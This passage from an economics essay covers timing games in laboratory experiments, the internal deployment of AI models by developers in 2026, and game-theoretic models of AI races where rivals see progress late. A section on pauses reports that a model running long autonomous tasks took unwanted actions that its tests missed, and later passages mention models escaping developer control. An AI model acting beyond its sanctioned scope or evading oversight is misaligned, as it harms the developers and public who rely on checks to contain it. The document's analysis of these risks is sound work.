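Running a game on a clock can move play closer to theory or further from it, depending on the game. McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects, who took turns in a centipede game, rarely ended it immediately, although theory predicts that they would. Cox and James (2012), in *Clocks and Trees*, replaced the turns with a running clock, and play then unravelled as predicted. They also studied the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone buys. This is a preemption game too, since a bidder who waits pays less but may lose the item. When Cox and James replaced the usual clock with a sequence of steps,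 bids came close to the theoretical ones, which had not happened in earlier experiments with clocks.

A clock can also help people find the best strategy. In an ascending auction, bidders should stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they should bid that same value. Li found in an experiment that subjects followed this strategy more closely in the ascending auction than in the sealed one. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) repeated his experiment. Bidders in an ascending auction can compare the price with their own value at every moment. In a clock game, the screen doesn't show traders when to sell, which may be why the rising price makes them nervous instead of guiding them.

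### Investors with private costs

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, tested a race to take an investment opportunity whose value moves up and down at random. Each investor has a cost that rivals cannot see. The first to invest gets the value minus that cost, and the others get nothing.

The 2008 version of *Preemption Games* describes an experiment in which 72 subjects each played 25 rounds, and the computer matched them at random into a total of 600 groups of three. The value of the opportunity tended to rise, but the opportunity could expire at any time. The researchers compared these groups with investors who had no rivals, and varied how the value moved.

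The results matched the theory. Competition made subjects invest at much lower values, and the investor with the lowest cost usually went first. Changing how the value moved significantly affected investors without rivals, but not those in groups of three.

To see why rivals make such a difference, suppose the value *V* of an opportunity grows at a rate *g*, and the opportunity expires with a hazard rate *ρ*. An investor with cost *C* would receive *V* − *C* by investing now, and this amount grows at the rate *gV*/(*V* − *C*). With no rivals, the investor should wait until that rate has fallen to *ρ*. If *C* is 60, this happens when *V* is 120 if *ρ* is twice *g*, and when *V* is 90 if *ρ* is three times *g*.

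Now suppose there are three investors, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100. The investor should then compare the growth rate with *ρ* plus the hazard rate of a rival investing:

*gV*/(*V* − *C*) = *ρ* + hazard rate of a rival's investment.

In equilibrium, an investor with a cost of 60 invests at a value of about 71 if *ρ* is twice *g*, and about 70 if it is three times *g*. The same change in *ρ* moved the lone investor's threshold by 30. Investing at 70 or 71 yields a profit of only 10 or 11, so even a small further rise in the value would increase the profit by a large percentage. The threat from rivals has to be large to outweigh this gain from waiting, and in both cases it is larger than the risk that the opportunity expires.

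In this equilibrium the investor with the lowest cost always goes first, because it has the lowest threshold. In the laboratory that investor usually went first. The exceptions presumably occurred because subjects with similar costs sometimes chose different thresholds.

Subjects in this experiment never learned one another's costs before someone invested, so the results support the theory of races with hidden readiness but do not show whether hiding readiness speeds up or slows down a race. Showing the costs to half the groups could test this. In theory, the subject with the lowest cost in those groups would invest just before the subject with the second-lowest cost became willing to.

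### Noisy duels

The oldest experiments used the duel. *Decisions of Timing in Bipolarized Conflict Situations with Complete Information* (Rapoport, 1990) describes one in which ten pairs of men played a computer version of a Western shoot-out. Each pair played 420 duels over three sessions. Both players had the same accuracy function, and the researchers varied the number of bullets each had at the start.

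Changing the number of bullets is a good test because players should take the first shot at a lower accuracy when they have more bullets between them. Someone who always waits for the same accuracy before firing would fail this test, even if that accuracy happened to be right in the one-bullet duel.

Kahan and Rapoport (1975), in *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Unequal Power Between Opponents*, extended the experiment to players with different accuracy functions. Ten pairs of men played 256 duels each over two sessions. Unequal accuracy is a harder test of the rule that both players should fire at the same moment, because a poor shot might be tempted to wait for better odds, and a good shot to fire early and use the advantage.

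Both experiments used noisy duels, so they cannot show whether silence makes people fire earlier or less predictably. No one seems to have tested the silent duel in a laboratory. It would be harder to test, because a subject may lose nothing by always firing at the same date against a rival who randomizes correctly, and so has no financial reason to randomize. An experimenter would have to examine the whole distribution of firing dates and check whether subjects take advantage of a predictable rival.

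Players in a laboratory duel could not profit from cooperating, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A late shot would therefore be a mistake or a guess about the rival, rather than a sign of restraint.

### Waiting for a rival to give up

People seem to follow the theory more closely in wars of attrition. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 of them in *War of Attrition*, based on a model by Fudenberg and Tirole of firms deciding when to leave an overcrowded market. The less efficient firm tended to leave first, and firms left at times surprisingly close to the exact predictions. Describing the payoffs as losses rather than gains made little difference.

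van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, in *Fight or Flight*, studied a game in which two players who know only their own strength can fight, flee or wait. A player wins a prize, plus a bonus if the other one flees without a fight. When the bonus is neither very small nor very large, weaker players should flee before stronger ones attack, so giving the players time reduces the number of battles. Their experiment supported the main predictions.

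In both experiments the players had private information, and the theory predicts that waiting will separate weak players from strong ones. People may find such games easier to play correctly than a clock game, in which all the players are in the same position and each has to guess who heard first.

### How much the results can tell us about real decisions

The clock-game subjects were students playing for cents. Firms deciding on a launch have far more at stake, which could make them more careful or more anxious. They also have months to think, while a trader in the Berkeley experiment was supposed to wait less than 12 seconds after the message. Haste that comes from watching a price rise every half second may not carry over to decisions by committees.

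Laboratory players probably behave more as theory predicts than people making a single decision outside the laboratory, because they repeat the game. In the Caltech experiment, waiting times moved closer to the prediction with practice, and Brunnermeier and Morgan discarded the early rounds because behaviour was less stable in them. A firm launches a particular kind of product only a few times, so it is more like a student in the first round than one in the forty-fifth. If it behaves like a first-round student, it is more likely to move too soon than too late.

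The players also knew things that firms have to guess, including the number of rivals and the growth rate of the payoff. Experimenters make sure of this because otherwise they could not calculate what to expect. The results therefore show how people respond to a rival's hidden position when they understand the game, but are little evidence of how people misjudge what kind of game they are in.

Random matching also removes the repeated contact between rivals found in real markets. Brunnermeier and Morgan shuffled the groups after each round so that students could not build trust, and found no sign of cooperation. Two firms that have competed for years might both manage to hold off, as in the late joint adoption that Fudenberg and Tirole describe, but these experiments are designed to prevent that.

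Experiments have confirmed the direction of some of the theory's predictions. People wait longer when they are less sure when their rivals heard the news, follow quickly when they see someone move, and invest sooner when they have competitors. The theory's numerical predictions have been less accurate. Players left a market at close to the predicted dates, and the third sale in the clock game with the short window also came close to the predicted time, but traders with the long window sold far earlier than predicted. The prediction that traders wait equally long regardless of when the message arrives failed in both the Berkeley and the Caltech experiments.

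In the preliminary study *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions*, Ruffle and Volij (2012) had subjects play a series of zero-sum games in which one role had an advantage. In theory, several rules for assigning that role should give each side the same chance of winning the series. Individual play did not always match the equilibrium, but the four rules tested produced indistinguishable results. This suggests one reason why direction is easier to predict than size, since mistakes that affect every treatment in much the same way can leave a comparison between treatments intact.

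No experiment has yet tested the most important prediction here, that visibility can delay the first move in one game and hasten it in another. Brunnermeier and Morgan's theory predicts such a reversal between the 50-period and 90-period windows, but they ran visible sales only with the longer one. The predicted contrast is even larger in the adoption games. Testing it would take two sets of payoffs, each played with and without the rival's adoption shown on screen.

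## Internal and public deployment of AI models

In a laboratory timing game, the experimenter decides what each player can see, whereas companies that develop AI models decide much of this themselves. Once a company has trained a new model, its staff can use it for weeks or months before anyone outside knows it exists.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. Public deployment means release to customers or the public, and some releases fall between the two. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those blocks and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

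Internal versions can be less restricted still. Stix and colleagues note that developers experiment with models that comply with every request, and might let an internal model run code on the company's computers or edit the software that trains its successor. They stress that outsiders have little evidence about these practices. If staff have a less restricted version, a rival that buys access to the released model does not see everything the developer can do.

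### Why use a model before releasing it

AI researchers are few and expensive, so a model that can do part of their work is valuable to the company that employs them. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Its income from selling access to the model might then be small compared with what it gains from using the model internally.

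In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code and that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only inside the company, raised their output about fourfold, according to a summary of the same paper by gentic.news. Anthropic also compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

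A model that quadruples output may speed up a project by less than four times. If the model does half of the work four times as fast and cannot speed up the other half, such as reviewing code or waiting for experiments to finish, the project takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original time, so it goes 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic's own account of its progress was also more modest than the poll. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic concluded that the model's improvement exceeded the earlier trend, but for reasons other than AI-assisted research. Staff had credited the model with major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use, but these claims did not hold up, according to passages quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

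Anthropic explained how it had made Mythos Preview with help from earlier, weaker models. That does not establish whether Mythos Preview then sped up work on its successors, and Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic said the details behind its most direct evidence were too sensitive to publish. Its *When AI builds itself* adds that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

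A developer that holds a model back also denies it to competitors, and the more useful the model is for research, the more the developer gains by withholding it. Suppose A and B each have 12 months of research left before their next model, and A already has a model that makes research 1.6 times as fast. If A releases it at once and B uses it too, both finish after 7.5 months. If A keeps it to itself for three months, B finishes after 8.6 months, about five weeks behind A. The same three months of secrecy would put B about eight days behind if the model made research only 1.1 times as fast, and more than two months behind if it made research four times as fast.

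Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that companies racing for a winner-take-all prize would increasingly keep their best systems, and information about them, to themselves. By late 2026 this had happened only in part. Anthropic still released three general-use models between June and September. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. Neither company had decided to do so, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

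Withholding a model is expensive. *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends this much needs either paying customers or investors who believe in its unreleased models.

Developers also hold models back because they consider them dangerous. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Outsiders cannot tell a delay for safety from one meant to gain a competitive advantage, and both give the developer the same advantage if its staff keep using the model in the meantime.

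### How long models stay inside

Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished a voice model more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

| Model | Known to exist inside | First public sign | Available to outsiders |
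|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | July 2025 | Olympiad result, July 2025 | Not for months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Leak, shortly before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only |
| OpenAI's long-running model | 20 May 2026 | Geometry result, 20 May 2026 | Still in limited internal use on 20 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Ten mathematical results, 1 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 |
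| OpenAI's model behind the October manuscripts | October 2026 | Hundreds of mathematical solutions, October 2026 | Still unreleased in late November 2026 |

The Mythos Preview case is the best documented, because Anthropic gave the date when internal use began. Early signs of the model's strength worried the company, so it ran its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. Internal use began on 24 February, and Anthropic announced the model exactly six weeks later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the same figure as a minimum. The public got Fable 5, a newer model with some abilities blocked, 15 weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview.

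OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition for school students, as quoted in the blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A few weeks later it released GPT-5, a different model. Acharya and Delaney wrote at the time, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, that the mathematics model would not come out for months. Rivals therefore knew what it could do long before they could try it.

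Even where the table gives two dates, the real gap may be longer than the one shown. GPT-6 Astra was solving research problems by 1 August, so it must have existed for some time before that. The table also leaves out any model that produced nothing its developer wanted to announce.

The lags for Mythos Preview and Astra, as far as they are known, are shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Rivals may still be no better informed than they were in 2022, because if models now improve faster, six weeks of private use may give a company a larger advantage than it did then. Public measurements don't settle the matter, because they cover only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that its estimate of the gap between freely downloadable models and the leading companies' models is probably too low, since the companies do not always release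 their best ones.

### What a rival can observe

| Sign | What a rival learns | Who chooses the date |
|---|---|---|
| Release | How the model performs, apart from what the developer has blocked | The developer |
| Announced result | The best the model has done on some task | The developer |
| System card | The developer's own tests, and sometimes when internal use began | The developer |
| Leak | That a model may exist, and perhaps its name | Whoever leaks it, or nobody |
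| Staff who talk or change jobs | What insiders believe, and perhaps how they work | The employee |
| Computing bills and data-centre construction | How much the developer could train or run | Mostly set by building and spending |

Announcements of mathematical results from AI models became common in 2026. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture that mathematicians had worked on for nearly 80 years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results on 1 August. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about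 prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant numbers behave as the hypothesis predicts, and the model raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

A developer can announce its successes without mentioning its failures. Willison (2026), who writes about software, identified the model behind the ten August results as an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said that each result cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, but Willison pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Without that number, a rival cannot tell how often the model succeeds.

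The developer may also have a say in when staff announce a result. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he made the discovery late on a Sunday and asked the company's chief executive about "my ability to announce", because Anthropic was about to go public. He published the proof on Friday, a day after the share sale. Other mathematicians had not finished checking it, though one told the New York Times he was 98 or 99 percent certain it was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

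System cards can contain much more detail, but they usually come with a release or an announcement. Competitors that read the Mythos Preview card on 7 April learned that Anthropic had been using the model since February, but by then it was too late to respond to the first six weeks of use. External safety testers may see a model sooner, but not always before a company's staff do. Of the three AI companies that answered a question about this in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, one had completed external tests before broad internal use, one had completed them afterwards, and one had completed only some of them beforehand.

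Leaks are less tidy. alexcloudstar (2026), in *Claude Mythos*, notes that an accidental data leak exposed Mythos Preview before Anthropic confirmed it. In October and November 2026, people found more names of unannounced models, as the Vietnamese article *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* recounts:

- Some users of OpenAI's programming tool saw "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics. On one account it had handled 19.8% of requests in a week, although the menu still offered only GPT-6 Astra.
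- The name "claude-fable-5-5" appeared briefly in a list of models that a piece of software had copied from a cloud provider's catalogue.
- A hidden label in the code of Anthropic's website referred to Mythos 5.5, and was gone a day later.
- Files that claimed to come from the training of the next Mythos were fake, and anyone could recreate their contents from the file names.

By 17 November Epoch AI had tested models called GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. The first of these traces was therefore genuine, but the next Fable model that outsiders tested had a different number from the one in the catalogue. A leaked name gives a rival little idea of what a model can do, though the usage statistics suggested that OpenAI was already trying its model on some customers.

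Employees can reveal more, as the people who spoke to Mills did, but a rival cannot easily judge whether an anonymous source is well informed or has an agenda. Researchers who move to a competitor may bring knowledge of which methods work, even if they keep their old employer's documents confidential.

Computing capacity is harder to hide. A large data centre needs land and a great deal of electricity, so competitors can often see it long before a company trains a model there. Outsiders can also estimate spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's was 433 million dollars in 2023 and close to 40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and that it is growing faster than OpenAI's. But a company can use the same computers to train a new model, run an existing one for staff or serve customers, so rivals can learn how much capacity it has without knowing how it uses that capacity.

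Rivals thus hear about some internal use. In Teraoka's duel with unreliable hearing, each shot goes unheard with a fixed probability that neither player controls. But an AI developer can often choose which of its moves rivals hear about, which affects what they can infer when they hear nothing.

Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has a powerful new model. If B would have announced a result from such a model 80% of the time, B's silence lowers that chance to about 17%. If B would have announced one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. If B has always publicized its results and then decides to stop, A will wrongly take its silence as reassurance.

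### Pauses that rivals do not see

A developer can stop using a model without anyone outside noticing. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended internal access to the model behind its geometry result. The model, which could work on its own for long periods, had taken unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests and a monitoring system, then restored limited access.

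By the time of the announcement, staff had been using the model again for several weeks. OpenAI did not give dates, but the pause had probably ended by late June. A competitor that would have slowed down in response learned of the pause only after it was over, and one that believed OpenAI was working at full speed during the pause had been wrong.

In August OpenAI announced a hold on training while the hold was still in force. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some work on Astra had resumed under stricter controls, while much of it was waiting for more secure computer systems. In September the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the press reported this within days. According to unwire.hk, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and OpenAI gave these exact dates on 18 November,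 almost seven weeks after it ended.

Rivals can match a firm's pause only if they know about it while it lasts. In Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption game, two firms can both hold off for years because each would see the other adopt and could follow at once. If adoption means using a model internally, one firm can adopt secretly and keep the benefit until the other finds out. Rivals may also assume that a firm that has paused is still working. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and called for a way for several companies to slow down together, with each able to verify the slowdown.

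A company may still prefer to keep a pause quiet if it thinks its rivals would hurry to overtake it. But if they are racing mainly because they fear being beaten, announcing the pause gives them a reason to slow down, and the company has to guess which kind of rival it faces.

### How far internal use resembles a duel

A duellist with one bullet waits for better accuracy because the shot cannot be repeated and the gun has no other use. A company using an AI model internally lacks these reasons to wait, since it can start, stop and start again, and it benefits from every week of use. It is more like a duellist with unlimited bullets and no danger in firing, who would start shooting as soon as there was any chance of a hit.

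A developer has a different reason to wait: the model might do harm. Suppose a week of internal use is worth 10 million dollars to the company, and an accident would cost 2 billion. If the company bore the whole cost, it should use the model in any week when the chance of an accident is below 0.5%. If outsiders bore half the cost, it would use the model whenever the chance was below 1%. The company can apply this rule every week and change its decision when new evidence arrives, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The rival's plans affect the decision only by changing how much a week of use is worth.

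METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why internal deployment might also harm people outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists model theft, misuse by employees, and models pursuing goals nobody intended as risks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The duel also misrepresents the effect of hearing a rival's move. A duellist who hears the opponent miss can safely wait, whereas a developer that hears of a rival's internal model has more reason to hurry, since the rival may now progress faster. In the launch contest between A and B, A's best launch date was month 9 or 10 when B's hazard rate was 10% a month. If B's internal model raises that rate to 16%, A should launch in month 6.

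Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of a patent race fits internal use better, because two firms improve their inventions in private until one of them patents. A public release would correspond to the patent. But an internally deployed AI model may help to improve itself, which the inventions in their model do not do. AI companies also keep competing after a release, whereas the first patent ends the race in the model.

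The comparison with a duel works better for steps that a developer cannot undo. METR observes that stopping internal use of a model removes the risks of that use, but that training a model is much harder to reverse, because the finished model can still be stolen. Publishing a model for anyone to download is even harder to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies or repair faults in them. The developer therefore has something like a single bullet for each model. It can keep testing before it publishes, but a competitor may publish first.

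## Models of AI races in which progress is seen late

A duel also leaves out the chance that one firm's haste causes a disaster that ruins every firm in the race. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races around this shared risk. In these models, what rivals can see of one another affects both who wins and how much danger they create together.

### Choosing precautions once

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. In the model, more teams or more hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

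In a simple example of how information affects such a race, two teams each have a capability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the larger value of capability minus *s* wins. A team earns 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and nothing otherwise.

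- If nobody knows any capability, even their own, both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its precautions by a tenth would win only about 5 percentage points more often, which does not make up for the extra danger.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets *s* at half of that capability. The winner has a capability of 4/3 on average, so the risk is 33%.
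- If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions, and the stronger team can afford only as much precaution as its lead. The risk is 42% on average.

The ordering agrees with *Racing to the precipice*, where the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. But when capabilities are public, the risk in a given race can be far from the average, depending on the size of the lead. A team with a lead of 1 or more can take full precautions, which makes the race safe, and this happens a quarter of the time. If the lead is only 0.1, the risk is 90%.

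*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also compares unknown, private and public capabilities in a race where a disaster would affect everyone, and varies how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. In all these models, each team sets its precautions once and cannot respond if it later discovers that its rival has cut corners, so the threat of a response cannot deter anyone from doing so.

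### A rival that speeds up in secret

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment. The paper appeared in September, the month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

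Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can occur only when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. It then arrives at some hazard rate and permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means moving at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold.

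A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate *e*^(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* is larger than *β*. In this example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, the discount rate *r* is 3, *g* = 1/2, and the hazard is a constant *λ* above the threshold. One more unit of capability then multiplies a firm's profits by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%.

Three values matter, each measured as a multiple of the current profit rate:

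- If both firms pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of 1/2, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each.
- If both race forever, profits grow at a rate of 1 until disaster strikes, which is worth 1/(2 + *λ*).
- If one races while the other keeps pacing, the racer's profits grow at a rate of 1.5, which is worth 1/(1.5 + *λ*) to the racer.

With a deployment lag *L* added, a new AI model stays inside the company for a time *L* before the rival can see it. The setup assumes that the AI model also starts to earn money and create risk at that point. At the start, both firms have been pacing, and both know it.

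Suppose A secretly starts racing at date 0. Its released models start improving faster at date *L*. B notices and starts racing too, but its released models don't speed up until date 2*L*. Between dates *L* and 2*L*, A's released models improve at full speed and B's at half speed, which gives A a permanent lead of *L*/2. With a lag of 0.35, this lead makes A's profits about 69% higher than B's.

The value of cheating is a weighted average of the last two values above:

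*w* × 1/(2 + *λ*) + (1 − *w*) × 1/(1.5 + *λ*), with *w* = *e*^(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*).

With no lag, *w* is 1 and A gets only the value of a race between equals. As the lag grows, *w* shrinks and A gets closer to racing alone. Pacing survives if this average is no more than 0.4, which for hazards between 0.5 and 1 means that the lag is at most

*L** = −ln[0.8 × (1 − *λ*)(2 + *λ*)] / (1.5 + *λ*).

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of racing while the rival paces | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
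|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh prove the general version of this pattern. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5 here, no equilibrium sustains pacing at any lag. Even a rival that responded instantly could only race, which is no deterrent because both firms prefer a race to pacing. If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1 here, pacing survives at every lag, because racing is so dangerous that a firm would avoid it even if its rival never found out. Between the two cutoffs, pacing depends on the fear of being caught, so it survives only up to the lag *L**.

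When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the rule uses an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The rule does not settle cases in which the effective hazard is below the upper cutoff but the hazard far above the threshold is at or above it.

Visibility helps only in the middle group of cases, and even there it makes pacing possible but not certain. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm whose rival is racing cannot reduce the danger by slowing down and would only fall behind.

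Progress on safety can partly substitute for visibility. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a hazard of 0.6 pacing would survive any lag. Patience also helps. At a hazard of 0.8, lowering the discount rate to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.35 to 0.56.

### How long is 0.35?

The unit of time in the example is arbitrary. If it is a year and the hazard is 0.8, pacing survives a lag of up to 18 weeks. But the discount rate then makes a dollar of profit a year from now worth 5 cents today, and racing carries a 55% chance of disaster within a year. If the unit is ten years, the discount rate is 30% a year, the hazard is 8% a year and the tolerable lag is three and a half years. Profits then grow far more slowly than AI companies' revenues have recently. The example can therefore be used to see how the tolerable lag changes with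 the risk, but not to judge whether six weeks of secret use is too long.

The model also leaves out some reasons for caution and some for haste. A disaster costs the firms only their own future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to others would pace more readily. Both firms also know at the start that neither has a hidden lead, whereas a real developer that agreed to pace today would have to wonder what its rival had already developed internally.

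### If internal models matter before release

The most important premise here is that a model has no effect until its developer releases it. But as the previous section described, developers use new models for their own research before release, and those models can already do harm. Reworking the example can show which of these effects matter.

Suppose first that a new model raises its developer's profits and creates risk as soon as it exists, but takes customers from the rival only after release. If A cheats, it starts to gain at date 0. B still notices only at *L*, and its response still hurts A only from 2*L*. A therefore profits for twice as long before the response hurts it, so the longest tolerable lag is half as long.

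Internal models also speed up research. If the cheater's top speed is 1.5 until its rival notices, and both firms race at speed 1 after that, the tolerable lag shrinks much further.

| When a new model has its effects | Hazard 0.6 | Hazard 0.8 | Hazard 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and risk only after release, as in Fudenberg and Koh | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Own profit and risk at once | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
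| Own profit and risk at once, and faster secret research | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Own profit at once, risk only after release | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk at once, profit only after release | Any lag | Any lag | Any lag |

If the unit of time is a year, the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.8 is about 18 weeks in the first row and about 3 weeks in the third. Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview would be within the first limit but over the second.

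Faster secret research also raises the upper cutoff, the level the hazard must reach for firms to pace at any lag. The cutoff is 1 in the original example and 2 when secret research runs at speed 1.5. At a hazard of 1.2, the danger alone was enough to restrain both firms in the original example, but at the faster speed pacing fails if the lag is more than about 0.18.

In the fourth row, a cheater can earn money in secret and faces no risk until release. If the lag exceeds about 0.61, no hazard is high enough to sustain pacing. In the last row, a cheater risks disaster from the first day but has to wait for the reward, so secrecy gives it no reason to race. A longer delay before release therefore does not harm pacing.

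The appeal of secrecy therefore depends on whether the developer gets the benefit of a secret model before it bears the risk. A company that uses its model to write code benefits immediately, but whether it also bears the risk immediately depends on what could go wrong. If the worst danger is that the model escapes its developer's control, internal use may be as risky as release. If the worst danger is that customers misuse the model, most of the risk comes with release, so secrecy is much more tempting.

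### A stop that the rival notices late

In the September model, a rival learns late that a firm has sped up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from two months earlier, models the opposite case, in which a rival learns late that a firm has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

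In the July model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only development creates risk, so the danger ends once both have stopped. Both then keep earning from the technology they have.

Suppose racing raises a firm's profits at a rate *α* of 0.5 a year and erodes its rival's at a rate *β* of 0.25 a year. The hazard *λ* is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and the discount rate *r* is 10%. If B sees A stop, B will stop too, because it would gain less profit by continuing than it would expect to lose from a disaster. A can foresee this, so if each firm can see the other stop, both stop immediately.

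Now let B notice A's stop only after a random delay, with a detection hazard of *ω* a year. The average detection lag is 1/*ω* years. During that time A stands still, B pulls ahead, and the danger continues. Measured in years of current profit, A gets:

- 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
- 0.74 if A stops and B never notices.

If B notices late, stopping is worth between 0.74 and 10. Stopping is better than racing forever if *ω* is greater than *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), which equals 1/15. If B would take more than 15 years on average to notice, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, even though both firms would be far better off stopping. Fudenberg and Koh call this problem noisy monitoring, although it is nearly the opposite of a noisy move in a duel, which the rival notices at once.

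Stopping first is worth the risk at almost any average lag shorter than 15 years, because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. At an average lag of 15 years, the two firms have only a 6% chance of surviving until B notices that A has stopped, but that is enough to make A indifferent between stopping and racing. In a less dangerous race between less patient firms, with a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 30%, the threshold falls to two years. In either case, lags of weeks or months, like those between internal use and announcement at AI companies, would not make an endless race self-enforcing on their own.

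When detection is slow, a race can continue if each firm expects the other to carry on, but both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium.

### Waiting for the other to stop first

Even if detection is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm prefers to stop second, because the last to stop has the better technology. After the point at which both would like to stop together, the game becomes a war of attrition.

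Fast detection keeps this war short. In the example, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5/*ω* years of current profit when *ω* is large, or about 0.6 years of profit with an average detection lag of one month. Each further month that both firms race costs each of them about the same amount, so neither can gain by holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under conditions this example meets, firms go past the point where they would stop under perfect visibility by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the detection lag.

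### When faster detection does harm

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where there is some chance that the rival is a type that never stops. In that case, faster detection can prevent firms from stopping.

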